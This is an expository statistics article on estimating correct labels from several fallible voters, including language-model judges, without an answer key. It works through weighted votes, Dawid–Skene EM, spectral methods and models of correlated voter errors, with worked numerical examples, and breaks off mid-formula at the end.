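# Estimating the correct answer from model votes without labels when the voters' errors are correlated

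## Combining votes when nobody knows the right answer

Label aggregation is the task of working out the correct label of every item in a collection from the labels that several fallible sources have given it, with no answer key to check against. Any such source counts as a *voter*, whether it is a person, a hand-written rule, a prompt, a language model or an agent built on one. The data form a table with a row for each item and a column for each voter. Some cells may be empty because a voter abstained, and the column that would settle everything is missing:

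| Scan | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malignant | malignant | benign | ? |
| 2 | benign | benign | benign | ? |
| 3 | malignant | benign | (none) | ? |

The analyst wants to infer two things from such a table. The first is the missing column, the *latent truth*, which is the correct label of each item, treated as an unobserved variable. The second is the quality of each voter, which in the simplest case is its *accuracy*, the probability that it gives the correct label. An analyst who knew the correct labels could count each voter's mistakes, and one who knew the accuracies could decide whose votes to trust. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) calls it a chicken-and-egg problem when the analyst has neither.

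Some of the early cases came from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, sought to estimate the error rates behind entries in patient records when no "true" response was available. Raykar and colleagues worked on scans in which radiologists of varying expertise mark suspicious regions. Only a biopsy can establish whether a region is cancerous, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and sometimes inconclusive. Online crowd work raised the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of strangers, some careless and a few malicious, labeling text or pictures of galaxies.

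In weak supervision, which produces training data without hand labeling, each voter is a *labeling function*, which is a rule, program or prompt that votes on an item's label or abstains. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists keyword rules, knowledge-base lookups, off-the-shelf sentiment tools and pre-trained models among the usual kinds, and it counts crowd workers as labeling functions too.

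Language models now fill the table in two roles. As judges, they vote on the quality of other models' outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes the hope behind such panels, which is that models from different providers, trained on different data, will make different errors. As answerers, they vote on the answer to a question. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) pooled fifteen models' multiple-choice answers.

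The obvious way to combine the columns is the *majority vote*, which picks the label with the most votes and counts every voter equally. The classical argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are right independently, each with the same probability above one half, then the majority is right more often as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 1. For example, the majority of three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. But the theorem assumes that voters are equally accurate. Raykar and colleagues give a counterexample in which one true expert is outnumbered by novices who all give an item the same wrong label, so the majority vote picks that label.

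### The weighted vote for voters of known accuracy

Suppose for now that the voters' accuracies are known. The best way to combine their votes can then be derived in a few lines. Let the correct label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, each equally common, and let voter $i$ cast the vote $x_i$ and be right with probability $p_i$ whichever label is correct. Assume also *conditional independence*, meaning that the votes are independent of one another given the correct label. The probability of a row of votes given the correct label is then a product with one factor per voter, which is $p_i$ if voter $i$ chose the correct label and $1-p_i$ otherwise.

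By Bayes' rule, and because the two labels are equally common, the odds in favor of $+1$ after seeing the votes are the ratio of two such products:

$$\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\prod_{i:\,x_i=+1}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=-1}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Each vote for $+1$ multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for $-1$ divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

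$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the *log-odds* of voter $i$ being right. The best decision is $+1$ when the sum is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. This is a *weighted vote*, which chooses the label whose voters have the larger total weight. If one label is more common than the other, the sum also includes the prior log-odds as a constant.

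No rule is more accurate than this one under the stated assumptions, because for every row of votes it picks the label that is more probable given that row. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, prove the same result by pairing each pattern of right and wrong votes with the pattern in which every voter's correctness is flipped. The two patterns give weighted sums of opposite sign, so the rule can be right in only one of them, and the log-odds weights ensure that it is right in the more likely one. They credit Nitzan and Paroush with stating the rule in decision theory in 1982 and trace its roots to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing.

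If three voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their odds of being right are 9, 1.5 and 1.5, so their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. When the strong voter disagrees with the other two, the weighted sum favors it by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds that it is right are then 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or 80%, yet a majority vote would side with the pair every time. Over all items, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, against 90% for the weighted vote. The weak voters never change the weighted vote's decision here, but they do affect how much one should trust it. The answer is right about 95% of the time when all three agree, 90% when the weak voters split, and 80% when both dissent. Six voters of accuracy 0.6, all on the same side, would be needed to outweigh the one at 0.9.

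Under this formula, a voter who is right half the time gets weight zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. On a two-way question, a vote from someone known to be usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. When all accuracies are equal and above one half, the rule reduces to the majority vote. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the weighted vote by $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi=\sum_i (p_i-\tfrac12)w_i$. A voter of accuracy 0.6 adds only about 0.04 to $\Phi$, but about 230 such voters guarantee an error below 1% if they are conditionally independent.

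A single accuracy figure is often not enough to describe a voter. A radiologist may rarely miss a cancer but raise many false alarms. A *confusion matrix* describes a voter more fully by giving the probability of each vote for each true label. With two labels, it reduces to the sensitivity (the chance of voting "malignant" when the region is malignant) and the specificity (the chance of voting "benign" when it is benign). The same derivation applies, except that the two possible votes now carry different amounts of evidence. For a radiologist with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.6, a "malignant" vote multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a "benign" vote divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. With more than two labels, the score for each candidate label is the logarithm of how common the label is plus, for every voter, the logarithm of the probability of that voter's actual vote if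 the candidate were correct. The label with the highest score is chosen. This best decision is as easy to compute as before, but its error rate is harder to determine. In *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (2025), Kontorovich and Avital gave bounds for the case of unequal sensitivity and specificity, for which they knew of no earlier nontrivial estimate.

Even a test record for every voter gives only estimates of their accuracies. A voter who answers all of three test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite log-odds weight. In an earlier version of *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) simulated committees of five and compared weights computed from estimated log-odds with a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The log-odds weights began to do better at about 13 test questions per voter in one experiment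 and about 60 in another. Without a test record, the accuracies must be estimated from the votes themselves, using methods that Dawid and Skene pioneered. Those methods depend on conditional independence even more than the weighted vote does.

### Agreement before and after the truth is fixed

Conditional independence is easily confused with plain independence, which means that one voter's vote gives no information about another's. Good voters cannot be plainly independent. If two voters are each right on 90% of items, they are both right on at least 80%, so they agree at least that often. Two plainly independent voters on a balanced yes-or-no question would agree only half the time. Competent voters agree more often because their votes all depend on the correct answer. Even specialists have written one condition in place of the other. The 2013 version of Berend and Kontorovich's paper requires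 mutually independent votes, and the 2015 version adds that they must be independent "conditioned on the truth".

A textbook example from Lazarsfeld and Henry (1968) shows how a strong association can vanish when one holds a third variable fixed. Of 1,000 people, 500 read journal A and 400 read journal B. Readers of A are much more likely than non-readers to read B. Splitting the sample by education changes the picture:

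| Group | People | Read A | Read B | Read both | Share reading B among readers of A | Share reading B among non-readers of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 260 | 52% | 28% |
| High education | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 60% | 60% |
| Low education | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

Within each group, knowing that someone reads A doesn't help predict whether they read B. The association in the full sample arises entirely because educated people read more of both. In label aggregation, the journals correspond to two voters and education to the correct label. The votes are correlated across all items, but if conditional independence holds, they are not correlated among items that share a true label.

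Whether votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed depends on the voters, and having them work separately does little to ensure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still correlate because the voters saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Fixing the correct answer removes only the agreement that comes from the answer itself. Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that their independence assumption is "not true in general" because nearly every radiologist spots an advanced cancer, so among malignant cases one radiologist's correct vote makes another's more likely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) calls the assumption often implausible for language models used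 as judges, since they share training text and prompt templates.

In the earlier example, six voters of accuracy 0.6 should outweigh one of accuracy 0.9 if their errors are independent given the truth. But if the six are copies of one program, they supply only one vote's worth of evidence, and the odds are 6 to 1 that the stronger voter is right. The weighted vote still sides with the six, because it can't tell from their accuracies that they are copies.

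With enough labeled items, one could avoid assuming conditional independence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) combines up to 13 language models by counting, for each possible pattern of their votes, which label was correct more often in training data. Thirteen two-way voters can produce 8,192 patterns. Assuming conditional independence replaces that lookup table with 13 accuracies, which makes the assumption very attractive when labels are scarce. One cannot build the table without any labels.

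Without labels, the analyst can see only how often the voters agree with each other. Suppose two voters agree on 90% of a balanced set of yes-or-no items. They may be conditionally independent, each with an accuracy of about 0.95. They may each have an accuracy of 0.9 and be wrong together on 5% of items, where independent errors would coincide on 1%. Or both may follow a cue unrelated to the answer and be right half the time. All three cases can produce the same votes. Adding voters gives the analyst more agreement rates, but estimating accuracies from them still requires an assumption about how the voters' errors are related.

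Language models share many of their errors. In the tests of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The fifteen-model majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This gap is weaker evidence of shared error than the 87%, because a majority can fall below its best member even when errors are independent if the other members are less accurate, as happened with the three voters above. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes the ten worth about three and a half independent ones. Measuring such correlations requires an answer key. Without one, we have to determine how much of the agreement in a table of votes comes from the truth and how much from shared error, and what we must know or assume besides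 the votes to tell them apart.

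## Estimating each voter's accuracy from agreement

Suppose three voters answer the same yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Voters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, voters 1 and 3 on 66%, and voters 2 and 3 on 62%. If the voters' errors are independent given the correct answer, two voters agree mostly because both are right, so the voter who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Here that is voter 1, and voter 3 seems the least accurate. If we also assume that each voter is equally accurate on both answers and that the voters are better than chance on average, the three percentages determine the accuracies exactly, at 90% for voter 1, 80% for voter 2 and 70% for voter 3.

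There are two main ways to estimate voters' accuracies from their agreement. One is to guess the labels, score the voters against the guess, and use the scores to improve the guess. The other is to solve equations that relate agreement rates to accuracies.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The guess-and-improve approach goes back to Dawid and Skene, whose model describes how a table of votes could have come about. An item's correct label is $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Given that label, voter $i$ votes $l$ with probability $\theta^{(i)}_{kl}$, which is the entry in row $k$ and column $l$ of the voter's confusion matrix. The probability of the votes $x_1,\dots,x_m$ on one item is then

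$$P(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\sum_k \pi_k\prod_{i=1}^m \theta^{(i)}_{k,x_i}.$$

The sum runs over every candidate label because the correct one is unknown. The product over voters comes from the conditional independence assumption, which the model uses nowhere else. A voter who skipped the item contributes no factor. Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole table. Fitting the model means finding the $\pi$ and $\theta$ that maximize it.

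No formula gives that maximum directly, so Dawid and Skene used EM (expectation–maximization), which alternates between two easy calculations. The E-step takes the current error rates as correct and computes, for each item $t$, the probability that its label is $k$:

$$q_{tk}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_i\theta^{(i)}_{k,x_{ti}}}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}\prod_i\theta^{(i)}_{k',x_{ti}}}.$$

This is the weighted vote for voters of known accuracy, except that it keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing a winner. The M-step takes these probabilities as correct and recounts every voter's errors:

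$$\theta^{(i)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_{t:\,x_{ti}=l}q_{tk}}{\sum_{t}q_{tk}},\qquad \pi_k=\frac1n\sum_t q_{tk}.$$

An item that is 70% likely to be malignant counts as 0.7 of a malignant item and 0.3 of a benign one. (If a voter skipped some items, the sums for that voter leave them out.)

The E-step relies on conditional independence because it multiplies the voters' probabilities together, treating every vote as separate evidence. The M-step uses one voter's votes at a time, so if the label probabilities were right, its counts would be right too, even for voters who copied each other. Dependence between voters therefore causes errors through the E-step, by making the estimated labels too certain.

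Dawid and Skene's data show how easily this can happen. As Walter and Irwig (1988) recount in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, five anaesthetists rated the same patients on their fitness for surgery. One anaesthetist rated each of the 45 patients three times on a four-grade scale, and the others rated each patient once. In the model, each repeat adds another factor from the same confusion matrix, as if three different people with identical error rates had rated the patient. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, also model every rating as a separate draw given the true grade.

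Conditional independence is probably least plausible for one person's repeated readings of the same patient. If the anaesthetist was repeating an earlier judgment, the E-step counts one piece of evidence three times, just as the weighted vote does with copies of one program. On a two-way question, three identical votes from a voter of accuracy 0.8 would multiply the odds by 64 instead of 4.

A full confusion matrix also requires a lot of data. With four grades, each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free entries, so five anaesthetists have 60, and the shares of the four grades add three more. There are only 315 ratings from which to estimate these 63 numbers. With so few ratings per entry, EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and Pullin and colleagues point out that it did so in the 1979 paper. An estimate of 0 is a problem because a single vote can then rule out a label completely,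 and the next M-step leaves the 0 unchanged. Pullin and colleagues avoid this with a prior that acts roughly like eight imaginary ratings per row of the matrix, 60% of them correct.

The alternative, often called the *one-coin* model, has one parameter per voter. Voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whatever the correct label is, and a wrong vote is equally likely to be any of the other labels. The model for the five anaesthetists then has five parameters instead of 60, but it can't describe a voter who leans in one direction. In a later study with Skene, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) had ten anaesthetists judge 200 patients. They estimated each patient's true category by maximum likelihood and placed the anaesthetists on a scale from optimism to pessimism. Under the one-coin model,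 a pessimist and someone who errs at random could get the same score.

### One round of EM by hand

The three voters from the opening example have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the two labels are equally common. All three are right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of items and all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6%, so they are unanimous on 51%. Similar calculations show that voter 1 disagrees with the other two on 11% of items, voter 2 on 15% and voter 3 on 23%. The analyst can observe these four shares but not the accuracies.

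A common way to start EM is to treat the majority vote as the truth. Each voter's starting accuracy is then how often it agrees with the majority, which gives 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The estimates for the two weaker voters are well above their true accuracies, partly because each voter's own vote helps decide the majority it is scored against.

For the E-step, the starting accuracies correspond to odds of 8.09, 5.67 and 3.35. When voter 1 dissents, the odds that the other two are right are 5.67 × 3.35 / 8.09 = 2.34, or a probability of 0.701. The other patterns work the same way:

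| Pattern | Share of items | Probability that the majority is right, first E-step | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.51 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Voter 1 dissents | 0.11 | 0.701 | 0.509 |
| Voter 2 dissents | 0.15 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Voter 3 dissents | 0.23 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

For the M-step, voter 1 gets credit for the majority's probability of being right on every pattern except the one where voter 1 dissents, and there gets credit for the remainder:

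$$0.51(0.994)+0.11(0.299)+0.15(0.827)+0.23(0.932)\approx 0.878.$$

The same sum gives 0.824 for voter 2 and 0.724 for voter 3, so one round moves the estimates from (0.89, 0.85, 0.77) to (0.878, 0.824, 0.724). The estimates for the two weaker voters get considerably closer to their true accuracies, while voter 1's gets slightly worse before recovering in later rounds.

After four rounds the estimates are about 0.884, 0.812 and 0.704. After that, each round removes only about an eighth of the remaining error, and voter 1's estimate takes more than twenty rounds in total to come within 0.001 of the true value. This slow convergence is consistent with Dawid and Skene's abstract, which describes the algorithm as "slow but sure".

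In this example, estimating the voters' accuracies changes the confidence in some labels but not the labels themselves. Even with the true accuracies, voters 2 and 3 together only just outweigh voter 1, so the best decision always matches the majority vote. But when voter 1 dissents, the first E-step gives the majority a 70% chance of being right, while the true probability is barely above 50%. Knowing this would help someone choose which items to send to a specialist.

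Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one. From some starting points, EM makes no progress at all. For example, if every voter's accuracy starts at 0.5, the E-step makes both labels equally likely on every item and the M-step returns 0.5 for every voter, so the estimates never change.

### Solving for the accuracies directly

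With two labels, there is a shortcut that needs no starting guess. Code the votes and the correct label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The product $x_iy$ is then $+1$ when voter $i$ is right and $-1$ when voter $i$ is wrong, so its average is $a_i=2p_i-1$, which is the voter's accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The analyst can't compute $x_iy$ without knowing $y$. But $y^2=1$, so multiplying two such terms makes the unknown label disappear:

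$$E_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]=\mathbb{E}[(x_iy)(x_jy)]=\mathbb{E}[x_iy]\,\mathbb{E}[x_jy]=a_ia_j.$$

The left side is observable, since it is twice the agreement rate minus one. For the three voters above, it is 0.48 for voters 1 and 2, 0.32 for voters 1 and 3, and 0.24 for voters 2 and 3. That gives three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two that contain $a_1$ and dividing by the third leaves

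$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{E_{12}E_{13}}{E_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8,$$

so $p_1=0.9$. The same calculation gives $a_2=0.6$ and $a_3=0.4$, which are accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. EM was still short of these values after twenty rounds.

The third equals sign relies on conditional independence to turn the average of a product into a product of averages. This step requires that whether one voter is right be unrelated to whether another is, which follows from conditional independence only if each voter is equally accurate on both labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives the step from the symmetry of its model, which has this property.

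Without the symmetry, the formula can give the wrong accuracy even when the votes are conditionally independent. For example, three radiologists might catch every cancer but also flag half of the healthy scans, independently of each other. With equal numbers of healthy and malignant scans, each is right 75% of the time. Each pair agrees on all of the malignant scans and half of the healthy ones, so every $E_{ij}$ is 0.5. The formula then gives $a=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, or an accuracy of 85%, which is ten points too high.

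The division also makes the formula sensitive to noise when voters are weak. With 100 items, the observed $E_{23}$ has a standard error of about 0.1. If it were 0.14 instead of 0.24 and the other two averages were exact, voter 1's estimated accuracy would be 102%. At 0.34, it would be 84%. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.01, and an error of that size moves the estimate only to about 89% or 91%.

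### Which label is which

The square root has two signs, and agreement rates can't determine which is correct. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce exactly the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing the correct answer to every question would turn the first set of accuracies into the second without changing any votes. This *label-swap ambiguity* affects EM equally, since exchanging the names of the labels and the corresponding rows of every confusion matrix leaves the likelihood unchanged. With $k$ labels there are $k!$ equivalent solutions, or 24 for the anaesthetists' four grades.

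More unlabeled items don't help, because the solutions fit every possible table of votes equally well. The analyst has to assume something about the voters, usually that they are better than chance as a group. The exact form of this assumption matters. Fu and colleagues require votes that are better than random on average, while Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most voters are better than random.

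If one voter has accuracy 0.95 and two have accuracy 0.45, the agreement rates show that the strong voter tends to disagree with the other two, but not which side is right more often. The average accuracy is 0.62, so assuming that voters are better than chance on average picks the correct solution. If we instead assume that most voters are better than chance, we get the mirror image, in which the strong voter is right only 5% of the time. Starting EM from the majority vote implicitly makes a similar assumption.

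### More than three voters

Ten voters form 45 pairs, and each pair gives one equation, but there are only ten accuracies to find. If the model were exactly true and the data unlimited, one set of accuracies would satisfy all 45 equations. In practice the equations are slightly inconsistent, so the analyst has to choose accuracies that approximately fit them all.

Parisi and colleagues do this with the *covariance* of each pair of votes, which is the average of $x_ix_j$ minus the product of the two voters' averages. Subtracting the averages removes the trouble with the over-cautious radiologists. Let $a_i$ now stand for sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals $2p_i-1$ when a voter is equally accurate on both labels. Two votes can move together because they are related among items with the same true label, or because both respond to the true label. Conditional independence sets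 the first part to exactly zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=a_ia_j(1-b^2),$$

where $b$ is the share of items labeled $+1$ minus the share labeled $-1$. For the radiologists the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so $a=0.5$, and the estimated accuracy is 75%, as it should be.

In the matrix of these covariances, each off-diagonal entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. If the diagonal entries followed the same pattern, the matrix would have *rank one*, and its leading *eigenvector* would list those numbers up to a common scale and sign. They don't follow it, because a vote's covariance with itself doesn't depend on accuracy. Parisi and colleagues therefore fit the off-diagonal entries first, taking logarithms to turn each product into a sum, which gives a set of linear equations. They then fill in the diagonal from the fit and compute the eigenvector.

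The common scale depends on $b$, so without knowing how common each label is, the method can rank the voters but can't estimate their accuracy. Weighting the votes doesn't require the scale, so Parisi and colleagues use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. They show that these are a first-order approximation to the best weights when voters are close to chance. The three voters from the worked example get weights in the ratio 0.8 : 0.6 : 0.4, compared with log-odds of 2.20 : 1.39 : 0.85. The approximation gives the strongest voter too little weight relative to the others, but this changes no decision here.

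Fu and colleagues reconcile the equations more simply in FlyingSquid, a weak-supervision system. They apply the three-voter formula to many triplets of labeling functions and take the mean or median of the results. The three functions in a triplet must be conditionally independent, but the others need not be if the user supplies the dependence structure. Labeling functions often abstain, so they represent each function by two variables that take opposite values when it votes and the same value, chosen by a coin flip, when it abstains. On average, an abstention then contributes nothing to the function's agreement with others.

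Averaging over triplets matters a lot. When Fu and colleagues used randomly assigned single triplets, performance fell by 23.8 points on average. Their theoretical error bound also supports averaging, since it contains the factor $1/a_{\min}^5$, where $a_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the size of the rescaled accuracies. That factor is about 3 if the weakest voter has accuracy 0.9 and 3,125 if it has accuracy 0.6. Actual errors can be far smaller than the bound, but a triplet with a near-random member is still a poor basis for estimating the other voters' accuracies.

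The triplet method is attractive mostly because it is fast. On a benchmark for finding mentions of married couples in news articles, fitting took 0.017 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for an earlier method based on gradient descent. A classifier trained on the resulting labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 49.6, compared with 19.3 for one trained on majority votes. The gain over majority vote was only 4.0 points on a benchmark for detecting spam comments and 1.6 points on one for classifying the sentiment of posts about the weather.

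### Starting EM from the equations

EM uses the full likelihood, which contains information that agreement rates leave out, but it needs a good starting point. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses agreement rates to compute that starting point. For the one-coin model, the starting values come from the three-voter formula above, extended to any number of labels. For each voter, the method uses the pair of other voters with the strongest agreement signal, which keeps the denominator away from zero. If the average estimated accuracy is below chance, the method reflects all the estimates about chance.

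Estimating full confusion matrices requires more than pairwise agreement. Zhang and colleagues split the voters into three groups, average the votes within each group, and treat each group as a single voter. A tensor decomposition (the three-way counterpart of finding eigenvectors) recovers each group's average confusion matrix from how often the groups vote together, two and three at a time. They then estimate each voter's matrix from how its votes vary with those of a different group. This step also assumes conditional independence, because given the correct label, the average of a voter's vote times a group's vote must equal the product of their averages. To match columns to labels, they assume that within each group the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one, though individual voters may be worse than chance.

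If the votes follow the Dawid–Skene model and there are enough voters and items, a single round of EM from this start labels every item correctly with high probability. The number of voters needed depends on $\bar D$, which Zhang and colleagues define as the average, over voters, of how strongly a vote distinguishes the two labels that are hardest to tell apart. On a balanced two-way question, a one-coin voter with accuracy $p$ contributes $(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.08 at accuracy 0.6 and 1.76 at accuracy 0.9. The required number of voters is about $1/\bar D$, times logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, since with fewer than $1/(4\bar D)$ voters any method mislabels a constant fraction of the items.

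Summed over voters, this contribution is twice the quantity $\Phi$ that governs the weighted vote when the accuracies are known. So, with enough items, the analyst loses little by not knowing the accuracies in advance. But many items may be needed. The number that Zhang and colleagues' proof requires for full confusion matrices grows with the fifth power of the number of labels, and with the thirteenth power of a term that becomes large when the groups' votes barely separate the labels. They note that it might be possible to improve these constants. The one-coin model needs far fewer items.

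On real votes from human crowds, the choice of starting point mattered less than the theory might suggest. These are the percentages of items that each method mislabeled:

| Task | Items | Majority vote | EM started from majority vote | EM started from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
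| Document quality | 19,033 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Relevance of search results | 2,665 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

EM beat the majority vote on all five tasks and made less than half as many errors on the bird task. The two starting points gave nearly the same results, differing by at most about one item, on the bird task. Parisi and colleagues had reported that EM consistently did better when started from their eigenvector-weighted vote than from the majority vote, so the benefit of their starting point seems to depend on the data. Stopping before EM was riskier. A method that used only a matrix decomposition mislabeled 49% of the text-implication items, compared with 10% for the plain majority vote. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such methods rely on idealized assumptions that real data don't meet.

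### How many voters the model needs

None of this works with two voters, and counting shows why. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of votes, together with the model's assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Two voters on a yes-or-no question can produce four combinations of votes. The shares of the four add up to one, so the data supply three free proportions. The model has five unknowns, namely a sensitivity and a specificity for each voter and the share of items whose answer is yes. Many different sets of accuracies therefore fit any table equally well. Walter and Irwig give the general count, which is $2R+1$ unknowns and $2^R-1$ free proportions for $R$ voters:

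| Voters | Unknowns | Free proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three voters are just enough, because they give seven proportions for seven unknowns. The proportions are equivalent to three rates of voting yes, three pairwise covariances, and one number for how all three voters vary together. The analyst needs the three-way number to separate the voters' accuracies from the share of yes items, because the covariances alone are not enough. In general, $R$ voters give $2^R-1$ proportions, and conditional independence keeps the number of unknowns down to $2R+1$. Each dependence between voters adds at least one more unknown.

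Having as many equations as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee a solution. If voter 3 guesses at random, both $E_{13}$ and $E_{23}$ are zero and the formula for $a_1$ becomes zero divided by zero, leaving only two useful voters. Even with three good voters, the solution is unique only up to the label swap.

In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. If we treat the majority opinion as the truth, 4.5% of the men had the condition, and the radiologists missed 14%, 25% and 16% of the cases. Maximum likelihood raised the share to 5.4% and the miss rates to 24%, 36% and 25%. The difference comes from men flagged by only one radiologist. The majority vote counts them all as unaffected, but under the fitted error rates, a man flagged only by the first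 radiologist has about a 27% chance of having the condition. The fitted miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men were affected.

Reader 2 appears to be the least accurate, with more misses and more false alarms than the other two. But Walter and Irwig note that the findings are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3. If those two tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree with each other more often than with reader 2, and the model would treat their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. With three readers, fitting the model takes all seven proportions, so the votes can't show whether reader 2 was worse or the other two were wrong together. A fourth reader would have left six spare proportions for testing the model's fit.

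## The ways in which voters can depend on each other

Readers 1 and 3 in Walter and Irwig's X-ray study could have made the same mistakes because they had the same teacher, because one had seen the other's notes, or because both misread the same kinds of film. Any of these would break conditional independence, but each would produce a different pattern in the votes, and a model that allows for one kind of dependence can fail to capture another.

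### Blocs and copying

A *bloc* is a group of voters that give nearly the same answers to everything, including the same wrong answers. Agents that share a base model are the obvious example, but apparently unrelated models can also form a bloc. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on the multiple-choice questions of Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. In a table of votes, the columns for a bloc are almost identical, but so are the columns for two very accurate voters.

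Copying is a one-way dependence in which one voter takes answers from another. The copier usually takes only some answers and works out the rest itself, as an agent might after reading another agent's answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, studied this problem for websites, many of which republish each other's data without attribution. An item usually has one true value but many possible false ones, so two independent sources often agree on the true value but rarely on the same false one. Shared mistakes are therefore much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

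To turn this into a calculation, they suppose that a source working independently is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and is then equally likely to give any of $n$ false values. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one copies each value from the other with probability $c$, this rises to $c\varepsilon+(1-c)\varepsilon^2/n$, because a copied mistake always matches. The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which one shared mistake multiplies the odds that the sources are dependent. The other factors come from the same reasoning:

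| Observation on one item | Factor | With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $n=10$, $c=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | $1+c\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 1.2 |
| Same false value | $1-c+cn/\varepsilon$ | 40.2 |
| Different values | $1-c$ | 0.2 |

In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source gets all five right, but another makes three mistakes and has two copiers, so the majority is wrong about three of the five researchers. The source with three mistakes and its closest copier share two true values and three false ones. With the numbers in the table, this overlap multiplies the odds of dependence by about 94,000. The two most accurate sources share three true values and differ on the other two, which divides the odds by about 14.

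This calculation requires knowing which values are true, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating the truth and detecting copiers, much as EM alternates between estimating labels and estimating error rates. If a source copies from $d$ others that gave the same value, they weight its vote by $(1-c)^d$, the probability that it reached the value independently of them all.

Even strong evidence of dependence doesn't show who copied whom, and two sources that both copied from an unseen third would look much the same. But if the values that two sources share are much more or less accurate than one source's values overall, that source is probably the copier. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of dependence on yes-or-no questions, because two voters who are both wrong must give the same answer. In the same example with only one possible wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds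 of dependence by only 4.2.

### Couplings between pairs of voters

A model can also represent excess agreement between two voters without explaining where it comes from. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* does this with the Ising model, which originated in the physics of magnets. Code votes and labels as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Given the true label $y$, the probability of a row of votes $v$ is

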